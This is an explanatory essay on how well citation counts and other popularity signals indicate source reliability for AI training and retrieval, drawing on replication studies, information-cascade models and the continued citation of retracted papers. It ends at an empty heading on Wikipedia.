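# Citation counts and popularity signals as proxies for reliability in AI training and retrieval

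## When attention is evidence of reliability

A popularity signal is a count or score of the attention a source has attracted, such as citations to a research paper, links to a website, upvotes on a forum post, stars on a software project, or followers of an account. Builders of AI systems rely on these signals because they must choose among far more text than anyone could check. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive has supplied training text for many language models, typically collects more than two billion pages in a monthly crawl. Nobody has checked all those pages for accuracy, but the links between them are easy to count.

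A source's reliability is the share of its claims that are true or, for a single finding, the chance that it would hold up if someone tested it again. Reliability is hard to measure, so a popularity signal, which is easy to measure, can serve as a proxy. How good a proxy it is depends on who pays attention to the source and why.

### Where an AI system chooses among sources

A person or a program picks some sources over others at roughly six points between the open web and a finished answer.

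1. Crawling. A crawler follows links and saves the pages it reaches, and it cannot reach everything. Common Crawl sets its priorities by harmonic centrality, a score for how few links separate a site from the rest of the web, together with PageRank, which counts a link for more when it comes from a well-linked page.
2. Filtering. Developers discard most of the crawl, often with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that the pipeline can keep the high scorers. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for ways of choosing training data, Li and colleagues trained such a classifier partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.
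3. Training. The surviving text gets unequal weight. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the developers dropped the bottom 40% of each topic by quality score and repeated the best text up to seven times, so any popularity signal behind such a score also affects how often the model sees a document.
4. Learning from feedback. Developers adjust the trained model using judgments of its answers, and here the signal is votes: raters' choices, users' thumbs-up, sometimes forum upvotes.
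5. Retrieval. Many systems look things up before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, as Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025), in *Making AI citations count with Asta*, describe it for their scientific research assistant, the system first fetches relevant documents and a language model then composes an answer from them. Citation counts can help to rank the candidates.
6. Weighing sources in the answer. When the fetched documents disagree, the model has to favour some of them, and the signals in view may be a citation count, a famous name or the number of documents on each side.

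An early preference can carry through to later stages. According to *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), the crawler visits well-connected sites more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives and take up more of the training data. Developers remove duplicates, however, which weakens the last step. The AI company Reflection started from 245 billion web pages for its Beam model and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A well-linked site probably gains more from having many of its pages in the archive than from having the same page there many times. The same report describes how Reflection used popularity directly when identical code files appeared in several repositories, preferring the copy from the repository with more stars and forks.

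### Reliability and its neighbours

Relevance, influence and usefulness for benchmarks are easy to confuse with reliability. A document is relevant if it bears on the question. Its influence is how much later readers and writers have drawn on it, which a citation count measures almost by definition. It is useful for benchmarks if training on it raises a model's scores on standard tests. A famous study that turns out to be wrong can still be relevant and influential, and a parish council's careful minutes may be accurate but have none of these three properties.

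In writing about training data, the word "quality" usually means something close to the benchmark sense. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what a typical quality classifier computes. Its builders take a small reference set that they regard as good and a large sample of ordinary web text, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. If it does this as well as possible, the score of a document x is

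s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of meeting x in the reference set and p_web(x) the probability of meeting it in the ordinary web text. A high score therefore means "more typical of the reference set than of the web at large". Truth does not enter the formula, except so far as true text happens to resemble the reference set.

For *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents under several classifiers and trained a model on each selection. The model scored 41.0 on a group of 22 tests when the classifier's reference was Reddit explanations and synthetic instructions, and 35.7 when it was Wikipedia, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The gap probably arose because question-and-answer prose is good practice for tests made of questions, not because Reddit is more accurate than Wikipedia. Similarly, Nait Saada and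 colleagues found in their own experiments that the "quality" such classifiers pick out looked more like similarity of style or subject.

This puts some sources at a disadvantage. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines the documents scored highest and lowest by a classifier built on the same recipe, and suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat the news-article format as a mark of low quality. When Reflection tested the *DataComp-LM* classifier on a small, deliberately tricky set of hand-labelled documents, it separated good from bad with an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers judged quality in a broad sense and did not fact-check individual claims.

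### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that all one knows about a finding is that it has many citations. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form for this case:

odds of "reliable" after seeing the signal = prior odds × P(signal | reliable) / P(signal | unreliable)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the signal is evidence that the source is reliable. If it is below 1, the signal is evidence against the source, and if it is exactly 1, the signal is not evidence either way.

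Suppose half the findings in a hypothetical field are sound, so the prior odds are 1. If 60% of the sound findings and 40% of the unsound ones are highly cited, the ratio of those shares is 1.5, and the chance that a highly cited finding is sound rises from 50% to 60%. If the shares are instead 40% and 50%, the ratio is 0.8 and the chance falls to 44%, even though many highly cited findings are still sound. Examples of famous papers that proved right bear only on the first share, and one also needs to know how often unsound findings become famous. Replication projects, which repeat published studies, provide real figures for citations.

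A modest ratio raises a low prior only slightly. If only one finding in five were sound, a ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance that a finding is sound from 20% to 27%. Multiplying the ratios of several signals is valid only if the signals are independent among sound findings and also among unsound ones. Three such signals with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a prior of 50% to 77%. Citations, links and shares that all stem from one press release are closer to a single signal.

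Unsound findings can attract more attention than sound ones if readers prefer surprising findings, even if nobody prefers error. Suppose half of 1,000 findings are surprising, and 30% of the surprising findings and 70% of the others are sound. Readers heavily cite 60% of the surprising findings and 30% of the others, regardless of soundness within each group. Of the 450 highly cited findings, 195 (43%) are sound, compared with 50% of all the findings. In this example, once we know how surprising a finding was, its citation count adds no information about whether it is sound.

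A paper can also draw attention because it is useful or because of who the audience is. In the log of papers that the research assistant Asta cited in its answers, Atmakuri and colleagues found that the most cited paper under medicine was about language models. Most of Asta's users were AI researchers. A count like this reflects what people asked about, and it's unclear whether sound papers are any more likely than unsound ones to get a high count.

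### Many judges, if they are independent

A serious case for popularity goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether any other is, then the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. An endorsement from a judge who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The ratios of independent endorsements multiply, so ten of them, with none against, give a ratio of nearly 4,800.

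If citations and stars met the theorem's conditions, it would be foolish to ignore them. But a star count records only approval, since it leaves out people who looked at a project and passed on, and a citation may be a criticism. If the judges are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The main problem is that the judgments aren't independent, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated".

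Judges who never meet may still not be independent, since those who have read the same misleading report tend to err together. Holding the shared evidence fixed can make what remains of their judgments independent, but it undermines the theorem's other condition, that each judge is probably right. When the evidence is misleading, each judge is probably wrong, and adding judges only makes a wrong majority more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. That seems about right as a default for popularity signals whose judges do not copy one another: more endorsements are better than fewer, up to a limit short of certainty.

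Correlated errors can put a low limit on the value of adding sources, and this is clearest for numerical estimates. If n estimates are equally precise and each pair has a correlation ρ between its errors, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand sources are worth about five independent ones, and adding more will never raise that figure above five. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies this kind of loss in detail and finds that the upper bounds on precision can be remarkably low.

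### When endorsers copy each other

Dependence is worse when people can see what others chose before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even rational people can then stop adding information. In its simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Before deciding, each person receives a private hint that is right with probability p and sees the earlier decisions, but not the hints behind them.

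Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, illustrate the steps with three people. Ann follows her own hint, so her choice reveals it. If Ann adopts and Bob's hint is also favourable, he adopts; if his hint is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was, which outweighs a single unfavourable hint of her own, so she adopts whatever her hint. Her choice reveals nothing about her hint, so the next person faces the same decision. This is an information cascade, in which people act the same way regardless of what they privately know. In the basic model it goes on for ever, even if they are wrong.

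For p = 0.7, the chance that the first two people both adopt is 59.5% if the thing is good and 19.5% if it is bad, a likelihood ratio of about 3. A thousand adoptions in a row have the same ratio, because the last 998 people were bound to follow the first two. The 1992 paper also gives the probability that a cascade settles on the right choice, which tends to p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] as the line grows. The table compares this probability with that for a majority of independent votes.

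| Accuracy of each person's own hint | Cascade ends up right | Majority of 11 independent votes right | Majority of 101 independent votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each person could see the earlier hints as well as the choices, the crowd would eventually get it right. A review that explains what the reviewer checked passes on some of the hint, so it is more useful to count than a star or a bare citation, which records only the choice. Because cascades rest on so little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can overturn one.

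Real attention is messier than the model, since some readers check, some know much more than others, and few see the whole history. But the basic pattern also appears outside theory. The 2021 review cites evidence that patients refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them, and a field experiment in which professional traders followed other people's mistaken choices over their own information.

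Philosophers disagree about whether a follower's opinion counts as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers someone who would repeat a guru's view whether it was true or false. Once we know the guru's view, this follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, so it adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle Goldman draws from such cases is not true in general. One reason to take this reply seriously is that followers choose whom to follow, and may choose well. Barnett's more general test is whether we should have expected the agreement in advance. If twenty people were certain to agree, their shared belief is no more evidence than one of them believing it alone. Similarly, a citation copied from another paper's reference list adds almost no evidence beyond the original citation.

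### Early leads that grow

Popularity can also reinforce itself when nobody infers anything from it, because people come across popular things more often. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described one version of this, in which eminent scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1976 and called it cumulative advantage. In a simple version, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to one plus the number it already has, so a paper with 99 citations is ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with 9. Two equally sound papers can end up with very different citation counts because one was lucky in its first year, and that difference is not evidence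 of how reliable either paper is.

Atmakuri and colleagues checked whether Asta, an AI research tool, concentrates attention by fetching the same famous papers for everyone, and found no sign that it does so more than human authors do. In their analysis, which they corrected in November 2026, the top 1% of papers received 10.4% of Asta's citations, against 23.2% of the citations in papers that human authors published over the same period. They had earlier reported a wider gap, 9.2% against 30.6%, partly because they compared samples of very different sizes. Other users with other questions might produce a different pattern. A more even spread of citations also doesn't show that Asta directs them to sounder papers.

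### When the measure becomes a target

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to cheat. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Faking weakens the signal by lowering its likelihood ratio. In the field where 60% of sound and 40% of unsound findings were highly cited, if half of the sources that lack the signal fake it, the shares rise to 80% and 70%. The ratio drops from 1.5 to about 1.14, and a highly cited finding is sound 53% of the time. If only the unsound sources fake it, the shares are 60% and 70%, and the signal becomes mild evidence against the source. Which case is closer to reality depends on who has most to gain from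 faking, and sources that cannot earn attention honestly will probably often have more reason to fake it.

This kind of pressure has already reached the first stage of the pipeline. Burns, who works at Common Crawl, reports that search marketers now track their sites' harmonic centrality, hoping to appear more often in AI training data and answers. One consultant has built a free tool that covers about 18 million domains. Burns advises that a single link from a site deep in the core of the web may raise the score more than dozens from isolated sites, but a site can follow that advice without making any of its pages more accurate.

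## Do highly cited findings replicate more often?

Replication projects provide a fairly direct test of whether citation counts indicate reliability. A team repeats published studies with new participants or new data and records which results hold up. Anyone can then look up each original paper's citation count. Most projects count a replication as successful if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original and the effect is statistically significant, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

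The best-known comparison found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. Several other comparisons found no difference.

### The case for a negative link

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined three replication projects. The first repeated 100 experiments from leading psychology journals and replicated fewer than 40% of them. The second replicated 61% of 18 experiments from top economics journals, and the third replicated 62% of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The projects drew their papers from set journals and years by fixed rules, so nobody picked a paper because it looked weak.

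The main analysis covers the 80 studies for which researchers had bet beforehand on whether the finding would replicate. These include 41 from the psychology project and all of those from the other two projects. Half of the 80 failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted each paper's Google Scholar citations from publication to the end of 2019, then used a regression model for count data to compare successes with failures within each project. Papers that replicated had, on average, 153 fewer citations than those that failed. The gap was about 16 citations per year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 27.

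For comparison, the average paper in *Nature* or *Science* received about 40 citations a year in that period, and the average paper in the psychology journals received 3 to 6. The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, but the differences among the three projects could be due to chance. The gap remained after controlling for the number of authors, the share of men among them, their seniority, the field, and the experiment's location, language and setting (online or offline).

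Papers that researchers had bet would fail to replicate also had more citations, so at least some experts doubted the findings that their colleagues were citing most. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to papers with interesting results, and that these results then attract citations. This is the mechanism behind the earlier example in which readers preferred surprising findings. The explanation fits the data but cannot be tested with them, because nobody knows which papers the journals rejected.

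Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found little sign that the extra citations came from critics or from weaker papers. Of about 2,000 citations that failed papers received after the replication results came out, only 12% acknowledged the failure. Papers that cited a failed study were themselves cited about as often as papers that cited a successful one, with about 26 and 24 citations respectively. Giving more weight to citations from well-cited papers, much as PageRank does with links, would therefore probably do little to separate sound findings from unsound ones here. Papers that cited a successful study were somewhat more likely, by 6 percentage points, to have appeared in a journal with an impact factor.

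### Three hundred citations, or 300 times as many?

UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, gave the gap for *Nature* and *Science* as "300 times more" citations. This almost certainly means about 300 more citations per paper. The paper's main text has no figure of 300 for those journals, but it uses a similarly awkward phrase, "cited 153 times less", for the sample as a whole. There, "times" counts citations and is not a multiplier.

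A rough check rules out the literal reading. In the yearly averages that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy plot, the *Nature* and *Science* papers get no more than about 110 citations a year. If the failed papers had 300 times as many citations as the successful ones, the successful ones would have received about one citation every three years, in journals where 40 a year is normal. Big Think's headline, *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*, gave the correct number.

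### Studies that found no difference

The negative link between citations and replication is much harder to find in psychology alone. Coupé and Reed, who have reviewed this literature, report that Yang and colleagues (2020) and Schafmeister (2021) both used the psychology project and found no difference in citations between findings that replicated and those that didn't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap within psychology is small and not significant.

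In *Revised*, a blog post with its code and full results, Arslan and Eleftheriadou analyzed 99 psychology studies. The papers that failed to replicate averaged 51 citations by 2015 and 90 by 2018, while those that replicated averaged 47 and 87. The margin of error around the 2015 comparison runs from about 34% fewer citations for the papers that replicated to about 29% more. This rules out a very strong link in either direction, but not a modest one.

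Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, had a larger sample of 190 replications, of which 80 succeeded. The original papers came from 27 journals. Their main model predicted success from a paper's citations, number of authors and journal impact factor (the average number of citations to the journal's recent papers). The data were 13 times as likely if citations had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis they chose, which they read as strong support for no link between citations and replication success.

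That reading may be a little too confident. This kind of ratio depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis allows, and allowing a very wide range of effects makes "no effect" look better supported. The estimates themselves are less decisive. If the model's logarithms are natural, a paper with ten times as many citations had about 1.7 times the odds of replicating, with a plausible range from just under 1 to about 3. In a simpler model without the impact factor or the number of authors, the figure was about 1.2, with a range from 0.7 to 1.9. The largest of these data sets is therefore compatible with either no link or a weak positive one.

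Dougherty and Horne also used a measure that needs no replication. A program recalculated the statistics in 45,144 articles and checked for errors that changed whether a result counted as significant. About one article in eight contained such an error. Those articles averaged 52 citations, against 47 for the rest. The link between citations and errors disappeared once the model accounted for the journal, the year and the area of psychology.

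### Why the results disagree

The studies' results differ partly because they drew on different journals. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample includes economics papers and papers from the prestigious general science journals *Nature* and *Science*, while the studies with null results relied mostly or entirely on psychology. The largest estimated citation gap comes from the 21 *Nature* and *Science* papers, only eight of which failed to replicate.

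Averages for groups that small are unstable because citation counts are so skewed. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five citations or fewer in their first three years, and only 1.3% receive more than 50. If seven failed papers have 300 citations each and an eighth has 1,600, the eighth raises the group's average from 300 to about 460. This alone would produce a gap as large as the one Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report for their whole sample. They were aware of the problem, and their result held up across dozens of versions of the model, but changing the model does not increase the number of papers in a group.

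The answer also depends on which variables a study controls for. A raw comparison mixes papers of different ages and from fields of different sizes, and both age and field affect citations. But some controls may remove part of what one wants to measure. If prestigious journals accept surprising findings on weaker evidence, a model that holds the journal constant hides one way unsound work becomes famous. The raw comparison is arguably more relevant to someone who ranks papers by raw citation counts, because that ranking makes no such adjustment.

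These studies support at best a weak link between citations and replication, and its direction seems to depend on the field and the journals. I am cautious about the finding that more cited work replicates less often, because it is clear only in a sample that includes *Nature* and *Science*.

A high citation count in these fields has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and it is not yet clear whether the ratio is above or below 1.

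### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers appear to cite a finding only slightly less after learning that it failed to replicate, though the evidence on this is also mixed. Citation counts might therefore become only slightly more informative over time, even if they are a poor guide to whether a new finding is reliable.

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, followed 204 economics papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. Those researchers judged that 111 of the papers failed to replicate, 41 replicated, and the rest had mixed results. For each paper, Coupé and Reed searched a pool of 112,000 others for matches from the same year and field with nearly the same number of citations in each year before the replication appeared. They then compared citations over at least three years after the replication. Papers with a failed replication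 lost no citations relative to their matches.

The follow-up was longer than in some earlier work. In the first version of their paper, Coupé and Reed (2021) point out that Yang and colleagues had only two years of citations after the psychology project reported, and that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had as little as one year for some papers. But the matching removes any difference in citations that existed before the replication, so the study tests whether economists react to failed replications, not whether highly cited papers were more or less likely to fail.

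Psychologists seem to cite a paper slightly less after it fails to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication, allowing for the usual rise and fall of citations as a paper ages. After the failure, the average paper received about 21 citations a year instead of the 24 their model predicted, a fall of 14%. The decline grew with time. The study had no comparison group of papers that replicated, so other events, such as general criticism of older methods, may account for some of the decline. Two earlier studies of the psychology project, by Schafmeister and by von Hippel, found declines that were not statistically significant.

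A 14% fall in yearly citations hardly changes a paper's total. If a paper collects 24 citations a year for ten years, fails to replicate, and then collects 21 a year for five more, it has 345 citations instead of 360. Any system that ranks papers by total citations would treat the two numbers as practically the same. Few of the later citations are critical, either. Clark and colleagues put the share at 3% to 12%, depending on the study.

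### What SCORE found

The largest recent test of replicability in social science comes from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across fields including economics, education, psychology and sociology. By the usual test, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

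Most of the replications were large enough that they should have detected an effect of the original size almost every time, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the failures as a group. Tyner and colleagues got replication rates from 29% to 75% depending on which of 13 definitions of success they applied. They also selected only positive results, and some of those effects would be expected to shrink on a second try even in a healthy field.

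About half of the published findings tested in these fields replicated, so the prior odds that a finding will replicate are close to 1. Citations could therefore add a lot of information if they are a good signal. If nearly all findings had replicated, relying on a poor signal would do little harm.

The Center for Open Science's summary of the SCORE programme's papers, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives no separate result for citation counts. The closest result comes from *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, in which Abatayo and colleagues compared many credibility indicators. They found a median absolute correlation of only 0.08 between measures of whether a finding could be repeated and other possible signs of credibility. This figure pools many indicators and is not an estimate for citations, but it makes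 it less likely that any easily collected number is a strong guide to whether a finding can be repeated.

Different ways of checking findings did not agree well with each other. A finding can hold up when the original analysis is repeated on the original data and still fail with new data. In SCORE, economics had nearly the highest success rate on the original data and the lowest on new data.

### Predictors that do better

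Experts can often tell which findings will hold up. In a prediction market on replications, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a given study replicates, and the final price serves as a forecast. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled such markets for 103 replications and found that the markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Survey answers from the same kind of people correlated with the outcomes about as well as market prices did (0.56 against 0.58). The strength of the original paper's statistical evidence, measured by its p-value, was also related to whether the finding replicated.

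A decision market uses its prices to choose which studies to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%).

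Ten of the 14 studies that replicated (71%) had a high market price, compared with two of the ten that failed (20%). A high price therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, which would raise a study's chance of being sound from 50% to 78%. The sample of 24 studies is small, and the ratio somewhat overstates the market's accuracy because it leaves out studies with middling prices, which are the hardest to forecast. Even so, nothing in the citation data is nearly as predictive.

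SCORE had people forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues compared prediction markets with structured group discussion and checked both against 37 replications. Each method reached an AUC of 0.76, where chance is 0.5. The markets classified 73% of the studies correctly and the discussion groups 68%.

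Machines have done worse so far, though they are improving. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the three automated systems built for SCORE could not tell replicable claims from the others. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. A third round used 41 claims about health behaviour. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center warns that the teams may have relied on the replication rates from earlier rounds, which were about 10 percentage points higher than the rate in the new set.

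The better predictors all draw on the content of the study itself. A forecaster, for example, can see that a sample is small or that a claim is hard to believe. Surprise seems to be a useful warning sign. In Dougherty and Horne's analysis of the psychology project, findings that readers had rated as more surprising tended to replicate less often, although the evidence for this was not strong.

### Why authors cite what they cite

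Citation counts are a weaker guide to reliability because scientists often cite a finding for reasons other than judging it sound. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, a paper about how the main US funder of medical research chooses its grants, argues that scientists pick references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. A strong, clean result that supports the author's case is more useful for this than an equally careful study with a null result. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, described citations as a sign of a paper's utility, not its quality.

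Dougherty and Horne list earlier studies that linked citation counts to more trivial factors: the length and punctuation of a paper's title, and the size of the author's social network.

Authors also copy references without reading the papers. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often this happens. They looked at a physics paper with about 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Authors who typed the reference from the original would mostly have made different errors, so the 151 repeats were presumably copied from other reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original.

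The estimate is probably too low, because a person can read a paper and still copy the reference to save typing. But a copied reference adds a citation whether or not anyone checked the paper. Papers that already appear in many reference lists also offer more chances to copy, which is one way cumulative advantage works.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the effect of such habits on a single claim. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures them. Greenberg mapped 242 papers about this claim and the 675 citations between them.

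He found that a few early papers with supportive data received almost all the citations to primary evidence, while papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received very few. Reviews and other papers without new data then repeated the claim, which multiplied its apparent support. Some authors cited a paper for something it did not contain, or cited a hypothesis as fact. The claim would have looked well supported to a reader who counted citations, but the evidence behind them was much thinner and more disputed.

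Greenberg's study shows that many citations can rest on very few observations, as in an information cascade. He chose one claim in one small field, so the study cannot show how common this pattern is. Counting the independent data sets behind a claim would be more informative than counting citations, but far more work.

### Medicine and other fields

Highly cited clinical research seems to have a better record. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) looked for later replications of 89 studies of medical treatments, each with more than 2,000 citations. Only 24 had a suitable replication. Of these, 20 (83%) held up, and on average the effects had not shrunk.

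An earlier study of the same kind, by John Ioannidis in 2005, covered highly cited clinical papers from 1990 to 2003 and had less encouraging results. Later research had confirmed 44% of the findings, contradicted 16% and found smaller effects for another 16%, while the remaining 24% had gone untested. Da Costa and colleagues say that registering trials in advance and better reporting rules may have improved replication since then. Both samples are small and the studies used different methods, so some of the apparent improvement may not be real.

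Ioannidis also ran the same analysis on matched studies with fewer citations, and found no significant difference in the share that later research had refuted. Da Costa and colleagues had no such comparison group, so their study cannot show whether citations helped identify the sound results. Most of their 89 studies were randomised trials, and 80 of them came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Large trials in such journals might replicate just as often with a tenth of the citations. The replications were also limited to those that later researchers had chosen to do, and many were pooled analyses that included the original study's data, which makes agreement more likely.

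The social science results have a similar limit at the other end of the scale, because none of these replication projects sampled the bottom of the literature. Arslan and Eleftheriadou note that all the papers in the psychology project came from reputable journals, which may hide a link between citations and replication that would appear across a wider range of journals. Papers from fraudulent journals, for example, may be both rarely cited and unreliable. Citation counts could therefore help separate the worst papers from the rest, even if they cannot rank the papers in *Psychological Science*.

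## Retracted papers that keep being cited and retrieved

A retraction is more definite than a failed replication, whose meaning researchers can dispute, because the journal itself withdraws the paper. The paper usually stays online with a notice that gives the reasons. Retractions are also public, and a program can look them up, so they are a good test of how citation counts and the output of AI systems that read the literature change after a source is retracted.

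When a paper is retracted, the journal publishes a notice, and PubMed, the main US index of medical research, tags the paper as a retracted publication. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, maintains the most widely used database of them. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, now distributes the database. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) used the October 2026 version, which listed about 53,000 papers retracted at least two years earlier.

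A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Gracia tallied the reasons given for about 12,700 retractions. They included errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers, a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, duplicated or manipulated images for 17%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. But they also included plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a plagiarised result can still be correct.

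### Why the count stays high

When a journal retracts a paper, its existing citations stay in the databases and new ones add to the total. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, traced the citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. The average paper had about 13 citations from before the year of its retraction, 3 from that year and 6 from later years. Half the papers had two or fewer of these later citations, and one had 844. In Gracia's random sample of 397 retracted papers from all fields, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

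Retraction can still slow the growth in a paper's citations. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared retracted biomedical papers with the papers published just before and after them. According to the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), the study found that yearly citations fell by 65% after retraction relative to the neighbouring papers, with a drop of 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

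Neale and colleagues had studied a very similar set of papers and found no such difference. Furman explained the conflict in a comment on the blog. Papers that journals later retract tend to start with more citations than their neighbours, so a steep fall can leave them level. If a paper gets 20 citations a year and its neighbour gets 7, a 65% fall brings the first down to 7 as well, and a comparison of only the later years would show no difference.

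A more recent study found that editorial notices had almost no effect on citations. Hugo Studd and three colleagues examined 172 clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, whose work they had reported to journals in 2019. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026), citations rose and fell in much the same way for papers with and without a notice. But the journals had retracted only 23 of the trials, and the notices came five years after publication on average, when citations were peaking anyway. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the PubMed study, doubts that the result applies more widely.

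*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* also suggests that retraction does not reduce citations, partly because the median number of citations after retraction kept growing with time. That is weak evidence, since a running total would grow even if new citations had slowed sharply. Furman and colleagues had the better comparison, and the average delay before retraction in their sample was under two years, so retraction probably does cut new citations substantially when it comes early.

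### Citations without a warning

Hsiao and Schneider also checked whether later citations acknowledged the retraction. They collected 13,252 passages that cited a paper after the calendar year of its retraction, so most of the citing authors had time to learn of it. A program searched each passage and the surrounding sentences for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" and for references to the retraction notice, and the researchers read each match. Only 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, about as low as the share of citations that acknowledge failed replications. The search could have missed some unusual wordings, but most of the smaller studies they review also found shares below 8%.

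John Budd and colleagues, whose findings Davis quotes at The Scholarly Kitchen, classified 247 citations to retracted papers and found that 78% merely listed the paper as background. Another 16% used it more substantively, for example as a basis for the later work. A background mention does less harm to the citing paper's argument, but both kinds add equally to a citation count.

Researchers are more likely to acknowledge a retraction when it is well known. In 2010 *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 72% of the works citing it between 2011 and 2018 documented the retraction.

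When a less famous paper is retracted, authors who cite it have fewer chances to find out. Many work from saved PDFs and never return to the journal's page. Davis found copies of retracted papers on laboratory websites, in library repositories and in personal reference libraries. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* examined 120 papers and found that only 98 had a clear retraction label on at least one public version. Authors who copy references from other papers, as the misprint study suggests many do, may not see any version of the paper they cite.

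Claims from a retracted paper can also spread through papers that don't cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that began with 35 papers that repeated the methods or results of one retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. Researchers then examined 161 citations to those papers. In 23 of them, the citing authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so a check of their reference lists would not reveal the problem.

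### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

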